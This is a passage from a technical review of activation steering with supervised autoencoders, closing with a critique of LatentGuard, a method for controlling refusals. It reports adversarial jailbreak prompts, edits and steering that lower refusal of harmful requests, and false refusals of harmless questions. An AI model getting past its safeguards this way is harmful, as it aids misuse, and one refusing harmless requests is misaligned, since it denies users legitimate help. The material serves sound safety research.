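To correct an edited activation, the method first mixes it with an equal share of noise ($t = 0.5$). For example, an entry that the edit pushed to 4 standard deviations, with a noise value of 0.2, becomes $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 2.1$. The meta-model then removes the noise in 20 steps, filling in the lost detail with values typical of real activations. More noise allows a stronger correction but preserves less of the edit.

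Applying the same procedure to unedited activations of the 8-billion-parameter model raised its prediction loss by 0.051, about a quarter of the increase from the sparse autoencoder. The correction therefore worsens predictions somewhat even without an edit, so experiments that use it need a control run with the correction alone.

Luo and colleagues tested the correction when steering with 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, towards three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), and for sentiment. In all three tests, the corrected text showed more of the intended property at the same level of fluency. For example, ordinary steering towards positive sentiment made one continuation repeat that the narrator was a very good student, while the corrected version described the narrator's fascination with the story of a girl born with a disability. They used language models to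 judge most of the outputs, but a larger sentiment test with a separate classifier gave the same result.

The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, so it may add little to small edits that stay within the training range. It also takes a lot of compute. The largest meta-model for the 1-billion-parameter Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 GPU. Larger meta-models gave better steering, and each 60-fold increase in training compute halved the gap between the diffusion loss and its estimated minimum.

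These experiments corrected fixed steering vectors, not edits from a supervised variational autoencoder. The same procedure could correct $D(z')$ or the result of difference injection, but the meta-model isn't given the label the user wants. If French complaints were rare in its training data, it might turn an edited activation back into an English complaint or into French praise. A sensible precaution is to encode the corrected activation again and check that $z_1$ still indicates French and that the other labelled coordinates haven't moved. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar model that also receives a text description, the layer and the token position, which could let the correction depend on the intended label.

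## Testing whether a latent explains what the model does

Even if a coordinate predicts sentiment accurately and raising it makes a language model write more cheerful text, the model may not use that coordinate when it handles sentiment without the edit.

### Readable but unused

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that can be read from a layer but has no effect on what the model does. The example adds one neuron to a layer of a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Yet a probe can read gender perfectly from the neuron, and a supervised variational autoencoder trained on this layer could also get an excellent gender coordinate from it.

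An edit can even make this unused information seem to matter. In a simplified example, the activation has only two entries. The first is the gender neuron, rescaled to ±3, and the second sets the number of the verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". "The man next to the counter" has the activation $(-3, -1)$ and "The woman next to the counter" has $(3, -1)$, so the model continues both with "is". Suppose we edit a coordinate that is read and written along the diagonal, $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, by giving the first sentence the second one's value. This moves the first activation by $(3, 3)$, to $(0, 2)$, and the model writes "are". Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women.

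Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, because it reads from one direction and writes to an unrelated one. They report that distributed alignment search found parasite features in real models, in tests on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The method trains a map so that swapping part of the mapped activation between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

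A supervised variational autoencoder normally isn't trained on the model's outputs, so it is less likely to learn such a link. Correlations in the training data can still produce one, for example if most feminine subjects are plural.

Grant and colleagues showed that edits can also work through pathways that ordinary inputs never activate. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network we don't know which edits succeed for the right reason, so we have no known answers to check a test against.

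It helps to look for effects from the start. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their effect on the output. The method runs the model on a request to answer "What is time?" in prose, but replaces one head's value with the value it has when the request is for verse. The head's score is how much this raises the likelihood of a verse answer relative to a prose one. A similar ranking could help choose the layer and site for an autoencoder.

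### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so a coordinate that predicts harmfulness will usually predict refusal too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent the two separately. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed template text between the request and the reply.

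Omitting the template tokens after the request lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2.

Zhao and colleagues then averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal coincide in these two groups, so the researchers used the model's mistakes to distinguish them. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.

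They computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, each as a difference of averages. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests caused refusals. In Llama 3, refusal rates at the best layer were 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

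To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, the results were:

| Direction added | Effect on an ordinary request | Effect on the answer about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model usually complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness | More refusals | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
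| Refusal | More refusals | Mostly stays "No" |

The harmfulness direction therefore made the model more likely to refuse in one setting and to answer "Certainly" in the other. A direction that only made negative words more likely could not do both. The refusal direction might only do that, since "No" is a typical refusal word. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

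In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of the request still indicated harm almost as strongly as before. A "harmful" coordinate would probably have remained accurate throughout but become useless for predicting refusals.

If a coordinate is trained on refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, its label could stand for either harmfulness or refusal. With activations from the end of the template, it would probably encode mostly refusal. Seeing more refusals after raising the coordinate would not show which concept it encodes. The test set also needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. If the coordinate encodes harmfulness, editing it should also change the model's answer when asked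 whether a request is harmful.

### Labels that change with the size of the edit

An edit's effect can also depend on its size. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered small chat models using edits of several sizes, with features alone and in combination, and compared the results with those from random directions. They call the full set of conditions a steering grid. People usually test only one cell of the grid, a single feature at one typical size.

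One feature of Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on sentences in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added multiples of its direction while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?":

| Multiple added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

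Adding more of the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply controlled them. At +500 (the average activation had a length of about 1,577), the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation. But only 12 of 96 replies at this strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for degenerate text flagged none of the replies at +500, so a fluency test also needs to measure word variety.

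A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At −200, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, the share written as a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the replies stayed almost as varied. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further coherent switch, partly because the text was already becoming incoherent at the sizes where its style changed. The clean evidence for a change of meaning therefore comes mainly from one feature.

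They also found an effect that tests on single features would have missed. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at −500 left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three together sometimes produced text structured like a recipe, with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount. Five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 replies, although they damaged the text in other ways.

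These experiments used fixed directions, so testing several sizes matters even more with a nonlinear decoder, which can change the direction too.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't determine a unique steering vector. For a small edit, the change in the model's logits (its raw scores for possible next tokens) is approximately linear:

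$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. For example, with three activation entries and two logits, let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

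Adding either $v$ or $v + v_0 = (2, 1, -1)$ raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so no one can tell from the logits alone which vector was added.

The argument makes the mild assumptions that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough for the trait to show up in the activations, and that steering has some effect on the outputs. It also needs $J$ to have a null space, meaning that some directions have no effect. This is not guaranteed, because a real vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has entries, but Venkatesh and Kurapath appeal to evidence that the effective rank is low. A bigger gap is that $J$ depends on the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian, and the proof does not show that such a difference exists.

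In the experiments, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and sentiment, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. Classifiers gave the texts similar scores with and without the random vectors. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that the researchers treat as negligible. Steering with vectors from two different extraction methods also produced texts with similar scores, even where the vectors' cosine similarity was −0.54.

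The outputs were not identical, however. Steering Qwen for sentiment moved the logits by 67.6, and adding a vector of equal length at right angles to the steering vector moved them by 62.8. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the null space of $J$ only indirectly, from directions in which activations hardly vary over 200 prompts, and later layers may be sensitive to those directions. The results support the conclusion that similar scores on a trait don't identify one vector as the model's representation of that trait, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes.

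The change that an edit makes to the decoder's output, $D(z') - D(z)$, is similarly ambiguous. Part of it may have no effect on the model's behaviour, and a different change might work equally well. Reconstruction provides some evidence beyond behaviour, because it requires the decoder to approximate activations that the model produces.

### Concepts defined by their effect on behaviour

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, start from a model's behaviour and look for the concepts that explain it. In their main example, a model is given a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for high-paid occupations and no for low-paid ones, and for those in between the prediction depends on gender. Occupation and gender together produce four classes of behaviour, and the method has to recover both concepts from the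 activations and these classes, without concept labels.

It makes two assumptions. The probability of a behaviour class $c$ has the form

$$p(c|z) \propto \exp(w_c \cdot z)$$

and each coordinate of $z$ is the only one that has to change to get from some class to some other class. In the example, changing gender alone moves a person with a middling occupation between two classes.

Training therefore combines a loss for predicting the behaviour class with a loss that looks for pairs of examples from different classes whose latents differ in one coordinate. Together the assumptions determine the concepts up to order and scale. Goyal and colleagues tested this on real biographies with simulated answers. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for disentanglement and informativeness were:

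| Training objective | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Reconstruction and prediction of behaviour | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Prediction of behaviour with one-coordinate changes | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The method in the middle row is the closest to a supervised variational autoencoder. It retains much of the information about gender and occupation but mixes the two concepts almost completely. Direct supervision would probably separate them better, since it assigns a coordinate to each concept label. Still, the result shows that reconstructing the data and predicting behaviour are not enough to separate the underlying concepts.

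Because the answers were simulated, these scores don't show that the method finds the concepts Llama itself uses. Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama's real refusals, grouping prompts by how likely the model was to refuse. A plot of the two resulting coordinates seemed to separate harmfulness from topic, though they judged this by eye. They left steering to future work, so it is unclear whether changing either coordinate would change refusals as predicted.

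### Can a flexible encoder fit anything?

A variational autoencoder usually has a nonlinear encoder, and flexible maps can produce convincing results from almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves this for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher maps the activation to new coordinates, replaces some of them with their values from another input, maps the result back and runs the rest of the network. If the output always matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding replacement, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

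Their theorem says that, with an unrestricted invertible map, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. It makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
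5. The network solves the task.

Under the first two assumptions, a flexible map can act as a lookup table that identifies each input from its activation. Swapping coordinates creates new combinations. By the third assumption, some activation produces the output required for each combination, and the map can send the combination to that activation. We then credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

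Experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and breaks off after saying that one of them gave something "to", and the model must name the other. Sutter and colleagues obtained near-perfect results with a nonlinear map on untrained language models, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

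The theorem doesn't apply directly to a supervised variational autoencoder. It concerns invertible maps trained on the outputs of edited networks, while an autoencoder discards information and is normally trained only on activations and labels. But adding a loss for the network's behaviour after an edit reduces the difference. Choosing the best of many trained autoencoders by how well their edits work has a similar but weaker effect.

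A nonlinear encoder can also compute a label that the model never computes. If an activation stores two numbers separately, the encoder could learn to compute whether their sum is odd, even if the model never does. So when the encoder predicts a label much better than a linear probe on $h$ does, the encoder may be computing the label itself.

Restricting the decoder or the whole map to be linear removes much of this freedom. This restriction may have little downside, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known examples of causal variables with nonlinear representations in pretrained large language models. Such examples do exist in small networks trained on artificial tasks, and some linear features need several dimensions. But *Parasite Features* shows that linearity alone is not enough. Three checks help reveal whether the map, rather than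 the network, performs the computation: testing on new kinds of input, reporting results for both simple and complex maps, and repeating the procedure on a network with random weights.

### A test protocol

Someone who claims that $z_2$ represents sentiment should run at least these eight tests, with the success criteria fixed beforehand:

1. Use held-out inputs from templates and sources that played no part in training or in choosing the layer and edit size. Include cases where sentiment goes against its usual companions, such as French complaints if most of the French training text is praise.
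2. Try several edit sizes in both directions, within the range of encoded values and a little beyond it. A reversal, or a sudden change to a different kind of output, means that the label holds only over part of the range.
3. Insert the reconstruction without an edit. If this alone makes the outputs more positive, the edit should not get credit for that part.
4. Add random directions that change the activation's length and angle as much as the edit does. Use many of them, because random directions can also damage text.
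5. Train another autoencoder with the same settings on shuffled labels. Shuffling sentiment separately within each language preserves the balance of labels there. The decoded change should be as large as in the real edit, and if the user chose the sign or size of the real edit by its results, the shuffled version needs the same choice.
6. Measure off-target effects on language, topic, length, fluency and accuracy on unrelated tasks. An edit that makes every review positive by turning it into an advertisement has not isolated sentiment.
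7. Remove the information by setting $z_2$ to a neutral value, and check whether the model gets worse at tasks that need sentiment. No change could mean that the model doesn't use $z_2$, but also that it has another copy in the free coordinates, at earlier tokens or in the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.
8. Swap $z_2$ between two inputs. The output should take its sentiment from one input and everything else from the other.

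In the control with shuffled labels, $z_2$ cannot learn sentiment from the labels, but the decoder can still use it for something that helps reconstruction, such as how emphatic the text is. Editing $z_2$ may therefore make the outputs more positive by accident. This makes the control a stricter comparison than a random direction, which is usually unrelated to how the activations vary.

### An invented example

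Suppose that a user tests an edit to $z_2$ on 400 held-out prompts, and a separate classifier labels the outputs:

| Condition | Positive outputs |
|---|---|
| No edit | 50% |
| Reconstruction only | 51% |
| Matched random directions | 54% |
| Same edit with shuffled labels | 61% |
| Real edit | 85% |

The edit raises positive outputs by 35 percentage points, but the same edit with an autoencoder trained on shuffled labels, which carry no information about sentiment, raises them by 11. Only the remaining $85 - 61 = 24$ points are attributable to the label. Subtracting the 1 and 4 points from the other controls as well would count their effects twice, because the shuffled edit already includes the effects of reconstruction and of disturbing the activation.

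A single shuffled run is also an unreliable baseline. If five shuffled runs gave 55%, 58%, 61%, 64% and 67%, the average would still be 61%, but the real edit's advantage would range from 18 to 30 points depending on which run was used for comparison.

The 24 points show that the labels helped to find an effective edit, but not that the model relies on $z_2$ to understand sentiment. Suppose the user asks the model whether each review is positive, and it answers correctly 92% of the time, or 91% with $z_2$ set to a neutral value. Changing $z_2$ can make the model write more positive text, but the model's judgement of what it reads hardly depends on $z_2$, at least at this layer and position.

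## LatentGuard, a supervised autoencoder used to control refusals

LatentGuard is the clearest published case of a supervised variational autoencoder used to edit a language model's activations. Shu and colleagues designed it to make a model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They posted the paper in September 2025, and NeurIPS's *Contributed Talk Session 1* (2025) lists a talk on it at a workshop on machine learning and regulation. (Zhao and colleagues also have a method called Latent Guard. Theirs detects harmful requests from a model's activations and doesn't edit anything.)

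### Fine-tuning, encoding and editing

Shu and colleagues first fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, to give reasons for accepting or refusing a request. The harmful training prompts came from SorryBench, a public set of requests that a model should refuse. They added adversarial versions, which are altered to get past a model's safety training. The harmless prompts came from a public collection of instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses that the two models learned to imitate. Each response gives a conclusion (accept or refuse), then the reasoning, then the answer.

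They then trained the autoencoder on MLP outputs from the fine-tuned model, using the same prompts. The latent has 2,000 free coordinates and 52 labelled ones:

| Labelled coordinates | What they record |
|---|---|
| 30 | The category of the prompt, such as violence or terrorism |
| 21 | The adversarial strategy, if any |
| 1 | Whether the prompt is benign |

A commercial firewall product supplied the category and strategy labels. The loss is the usual one for direct supervision,

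$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + 0.2\,L_{label} + 0.2\,D_{KL}$$

with the KL weight rising over the first 10,000 steps. After training, they kept only the labelled coordinates with an accuracy above 90% for editing.

The edited activations go back into the model by replacement. With strength $a$ and a scaling factor $s$, the new value of coordinate $i$ is

$$z'_{c,i} = \begin{cases} a\,s & \text{if the edit amplifies } i \\ -a\,s & \text{if the edit suppresses } i \\ z_{c,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

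An edit meant to cause refusals amplifies the coordinates for the detected adversarial strategy and suppresses the benign indicator, and an edit meant to prevent refusals does the opposite. In the paper's examples $s = 2$, so a strength of 2.5 sets the edited coordinates to 5 or −5. The strengths ranged from 0 to 20 in steps of 2.5. At 20, the coordinates are set to ±40, where the decoder is surely extrapolating.

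### Refusal rates at each stage

The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. AdvBench is a set of plainly worded harmful requests, and A, B and C are three sets of adversarial prompts. These are the percentages of prompts refused:

| Model and prompts | Original model | After fine-tuning | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, harmless | 0.0 | 41.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 3.9 | 98.4 | 100 |
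| Qwen3-8B, set A | 2.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, set B | 0.7 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, set C | 0.0 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| Mistral-7B, harmless | 0.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 3.1 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, set A | 0.0 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, set B | 0.7 | 87.5 | 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B, set C | 0.0 | 85.9 | 99.2 |

Editing had its largest effect on harmless prompts, where it removed refusals that fine-tuning had introduced. The original Qwen model refused none of these prompts. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain on harmful prompts. On Qwen, it raised the AdvBench refusal rate by 94.5 percentage points, and editing added 1.6. Editing contributed more on the adversarial sets, between 3 and 13 points on each model.

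A refusal rate of 41% on everyday instructions is very high. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on safety data and measured refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The base model refused 17.2% of them. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 62.4%, but fine-tuning with written reasoning raised it only to 24.0%. LatentGuard's fine-tuning also used written reasoning, and its test prompts were much easier to recognise as harmless, so something specific to its fine-tuning probably went wrong.

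In one of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned model was asked to describe the structure of an atom. It continued the prompt with a made-up request for dangerous medical instructions, then refused that request. This looks more like a fault in the training data or the prompt format than a case of the model wrongly treating the question about atoms as harmful. If so, better fine-tuning might be a simpler fix than an autoencoder.

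Changing the training responses can reduce refusals of harmless prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on refusals that consisted of a stock apology followed by an explanation, and the model answered 49% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When they trained it on the explanations alone, it answered 75%. It also complied with slightly more harmful requests, 4% instead of 1% on AdvBench and 6% instead of 0% on another set. Shu and colleagues tried only one fine-tuning recipe, so we don't know how much of the problem a different recipe would have left for editing to solve.

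The starting refusal rate for AdvBench is also hard to believe. According to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B refuses 98.3% of direct AdvBench requests without any added defence, whereas LatentGuard's table has 3.9%. LatentGuard may have used the pretrained version of Qwen instead of the chat version, or its automated refusal classifier may have missed refusals that weren't in the fine-tuned model's format. The language model Claude also rated the safety of each response from 0 to 1, and these scores give some support to the second explanation. The original Qwen model scored 0.89 on AdvBench, which would be odd if it had complied with 96% of the requests. The original Mistral model scored 0.41 with a similar refusal rate. If the classifier did miss refusals, fine-tuning improved Qwen much less than the table suggests.

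### Most of the benefit appears at strength 0

For Qwen, the paper includes heat maps of the refusal rate at eight layers and nine edit strengths. By the editing rule, a strength of 0 sets the amplified and suppressed coordinates to zero and then replaces the original activations with the decoded ones. Even this had a large effect on harmless prompts:

| Prompts | No autoencoder | Strength 0, range across layers | Strength 0, average across layers | Best reported edit |
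|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 41% | 4–31% | 12% | 0% |
| Set A | 94% | 84–95% | 90% | 98% |
| Set B | 79% | 56–87% | 77% | 92% |
| Set C | 91% | 89–97% | 93% | 99% |

On average, passing the activations through the autoencoder at strength 0 removed about 29 of the 41 points of false refusals and left refusals of adversarial prompts almost unchanged. At layer 13, the best layer for harmless prompts, it removed 37 of the 41 points. So most of the selectivity that the paper attributes to targeted edits appeared without pushing any coordinate towards "benign" or "attack".

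The labels don't explain the drop in refusals well. When the encoder recognises a harmless prompt, the benign indicator is positive and the strategy coordinates are negative. Setting them all to zero makes the prompt look less benign and more like an attack, which should cause more refusals. The labels could still be responsible if the encoder had mistaken the falsely refused prompts for attacks, because zeroing would then make those prompts look more benign.

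The simpler explanation is that reconstruction discards whatever was causing the false refusals. A decoder trained on noisy latents tends to output typical activations, and a habit as unusual as inventing a dangerous request may depend on atypical ones. The paper lacks a control that decodes the latent without changing it. If harmless refusals also fell to about 12% in that control, most of the improvement would have little to do with the labelled coordinates. The paper has no such heat maps for Mistral, so we can't make the same comparison there.

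### Choosing the layer and strength on the test prompts

Eight layers and nine strengths give 72 settings. For sets A, B and C on Qwen, the "after editing" figures in the results table are the best cells of the heat maps, so Shu and colleagues chose the settings on the same prompts they used to report the results. They also chose different settings for different sets, using layer 17 for sets A and C and layer 23 for set B.

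The LatentGuard paper doesn't give the number of test prompts, but 29 of the 30 refusal rates are within 0.1 percentage points of a multiple of 1/128, so there were probably 128 prompts in each set. The improvement on set A, from 94.4% to 97.7%, would then be about four prompts. If all 72 settings had a true refusal rate of 94.4%, and each were tested on its own random sample of 128 prompts, the best would typically reach about 98% by luck. The settings actually shared their prompts, which reduces the role of luck, but an improvement of four prompts still isn't convincing.

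Shu and colleagues describe the gains as statistically significant in the abstract of the workshop version, but the preprint gives no significance tests. It reports averages over three runs and standard deviations "below 10%" for refusal rates, which is a loose bound when some gains are 2 or 3 points. The fall in harmless refusals from 41.4% to zero is far too large to be due to chance. The gains of 13 points on set B and 8 on set C are probably real too, although selection will have inflated them.

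A deployed system can't pick a layer according to which test set a prompt belongs to. These are the refusal rates on Qwen when every prompt gets the same layer and strength:

| Setting | Harmless | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 41% | 94% | 79% | 91% |
| Layer 17, strength 2.5 | 5% | 98% | 61% | 99% |
| Layer 23, strength 2.5 | 14% | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| Layer 15, strength 7.5 | 1% | 91% | 85% | 95% |

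The setting that is best for sets A and C makes the results on set B considerably worse. Layer 15 is a good compromise. It nearly eliminates false refusals and leaves refusals of adversarial prompts slightly higher on average than before. This result is useful, though less impressive than the headline one, and it would need to be confirmed on new prompts because picking layer 15 from the heat maps also uses the test data.

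The heat maps also show that strong edits usually reduce refusals of adversarial prompts. In 21 of the 24 combinations of layer and adversarial set, the refusal rate was lower at strength 20 than at strength 0. At layer 17, refusals on set B fell steadily from 64% at strength 0 to 36% at strength 12.5 and 27% at strength 20. If the strategy coordinates worked as labelled, amplifying them should increase refusals, at least until the text becomes incoherent. The rate probably falls because the decoder's output stops making sense so far outside its training range. The heat maps may instead use the refusal-preventing edit for every prompt, as their captions don't specify which edit they show. The decline would then be expected, but the gains at small strengths would be hard to explain.

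### Who decides which edit a prompt gets?

LatentGuard makes opposite edits for harmful and harmless prompts, so it needs a way to tell them apart first. Shu and colleagues refer to "detected attack strategies" but don't describe a detector for use at test time or report its error rate. If they chose the edit from the known type of each test prompt, the results measure how well the two edits work when every prompt is classified correctly.

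If both edits worked perfectly, the defence would refuse exactly the requests that the detector flagged as harmful. With 1,000 requests, of which 950 are harmless, and a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it would refuse about 48 harmless requests and answer two or three harmful ones. A program that printed a stock refusal for every flagged request would make the same mistakes without using an autoencoder. The edits could add refusals with reasons in the model's own words, or some control over borderline cases.

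*AlphaSteer* describes conditional steering methods, which add a refusal vector only if the prompt's activation passes a threshold. LatentGuard's benign indicator could also be used to decide when to steer, since the encoder already computes it for every prompt. We would need to know the indicator's accuracy on new prompts, which the LatentGuard paper doesn't report.

The wrong edit could also do harm. *Steering Externalities* (2026) used harmful requests with no adversarial changes to test steering meant to make models more compliant. The refusal rate fell from 85% to 79% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 25% to 11% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 85% to 53% on Gemma-7B-it. LatentGuard's refusal-preventing edit might have a similar effect on any harmful prompt the detector misses. A fair test would apply both edits to both kinds of prompt and report all four results.

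### Did the labelled coordinates learn their labels?

Shu and colleagues report that the label loss settled at around 0.3. It's unclear whether this is a good result, because their formula sums the loss over the 52 labels, but many programs average it instead. Averaging is the default in PyTorch, the most common library for this kind of work.

A useful comparison is a classifier that ignores the prompt and always predicts how common each label is. Suppose that the 30 categories are equally common, that the 21 strategies are too, and that half of the prompts are benign. The classifier's loss is then

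$$30 \times 0.146 + 21 \times 0.191 + 0.693 \approx 9.1$$

summed over the labels, or 0.175 on average. If the reported 0.3 is a sum, the coordinates learned the labels very well. If it's an average, they did worse than a constant guess. Uneven frequencies wouldn't rescue the average, because they would make the constant guess better still.

Successfully trained coordinates can have a higher loss than a constant guess because the KL term keeps their predicted probabilities close to 50%. Coordinates that always gave the correct answer a probability of 74% would have perfect accuracy and an average loss of 0.30. Useless coordinates would have the same average loss if they gave every label a probability of 21% for every prompt.

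Passing the accuracy filter doesn't show that a coordinate detects its label, because most of the labels are rare. If the classes are equally common, a coordinate that always predicts "absent" would pass for any category or strategy. Only the benign indicator is common enough for passing the threshold to be much evidence. Balanced accuracy for each of the 52 coordinates would have shown which ones detect their labels.

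The KL divergence, reported as below 1, has the same ambiguity. If it is an average over the 2,052 coordinates, the latent could carry up to about 2,000 nats of information. If it is a total, the latent carries less than 1 nat, barely enough for one yes-or-no label. In that case, the decoder would return nearly the same activation for every prompt, and replacing the MLP output with its average might reduce false refusals just as well, which would be easy to test. The reported reconstruction loss, below 0.1, doesn't resolve the ambiguity without the variance of the activations.

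The paper also reports no disentanglement scores. Shu and colleagues call the latent disentangled because the labelled coordinates have their own loss term, but they don't test the 2,000 free coordinates for leakage, or test whether editing one strategy's coordinate affects prompts that use that strategy more than other prompts. Without that second test, the evidence supports one general direction between "refuse" and "answer" at least as well as it supports 52 separate factors.

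### More refusals are not always safer

On set B, editing raised Qwen's refusal rate from 79% to 92%, but its safety score only rose from 0.97 to 0.98. Most of the additional refusals must have replaced responses that Claude already rated as safe. Strangely, Mistral's safety score on set C fell from 0.92 to 0.90, even though editing raised its refusal rate from 0% to 99.2%.

An example in the paper shows how this can happen. The prompt, which counts as adversarial, is a question about the common causes of elderly people falling on stairs. Before the edit, the model gave ordinary advice about loose rugs, wet floors and poor lighting. After the edit, it refused, calling the question a "thinly veiled attempt" to learn how to hurt elderly people. Shu and colleagues present this as an improvement. The prompt may well come from a harmful request, but the original answer was harmless and probably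 useful, so a reader could equally count the change as a new false refusal.

The evidence that harmless answers stay good is also weak. On Qwen, the fluency score for harmless prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.97 after editing, but this score is based on perplexity, which is also low for bland or repetitive text. Supporting the claim that utility doesn't suffer would require results on factual and reasoning tasks before and after the edit.

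### Missing comparisons

Shu and colleagues write in their introduction that LatentGuard outperforms unsupervised latent steering, but their experiments compare only the original, fine-tuned and edited models and include no other steering method.

The most important missing baseline is a plain steering vector, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues computed from 256 pairs of prompts and used on Qwen3-8B. If subtracting such a vector from the fine-tuned model's activations also removed the false refusals, the autoencoder would have little advantage.

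*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also steered with random sets of the same number of sparse autoencoder latents, and with random directions, to check that its chosen latents were special. The equivalent control for LatentGuard would set an equal number of randomly chosen free coordinates to ±5.

*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) tested whether its edit caused refusals or just made harmful prompts look harmless inside the model. The comparison edit moved the activations the same distance towards the average for safe prompts. With it, the model refused 57.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 95.8% under the actual method. The comparison edit also reduced a harmfulness probe's score to 0.31 of its original value, while the actual method kept it at 0.87. The same question applies to LatentGuard's refusal-preventing edit, which might work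 by reducing the evidence of harm that reaches the later layers. This would do no damage on an atomic physics question, but it would if a harmful request received that edit by mistake.

The harmful requests in the test sets come from different collections than the training ones, but the adversarial sets use the same families of strategies as the fine-tuning data and the autoencoder's labels. The results therefore show how LatentGuard handles new requests that use familiar adversarial strategies. Shu and colleagues leave unseen strategies to future work.

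### The limitations that the paper acknowledges

Shu and colleagues name four limitations. The labels come from an automatic classifier, whose errors could end up in the latent. The method covers only MLP activations, and extending it to attention would require new labels and might affect disentanglement. The method may not work on other models, especially smaller ones or ones with compressed weights. Running the encoder and decoder in real time needs a more efficient implementation.

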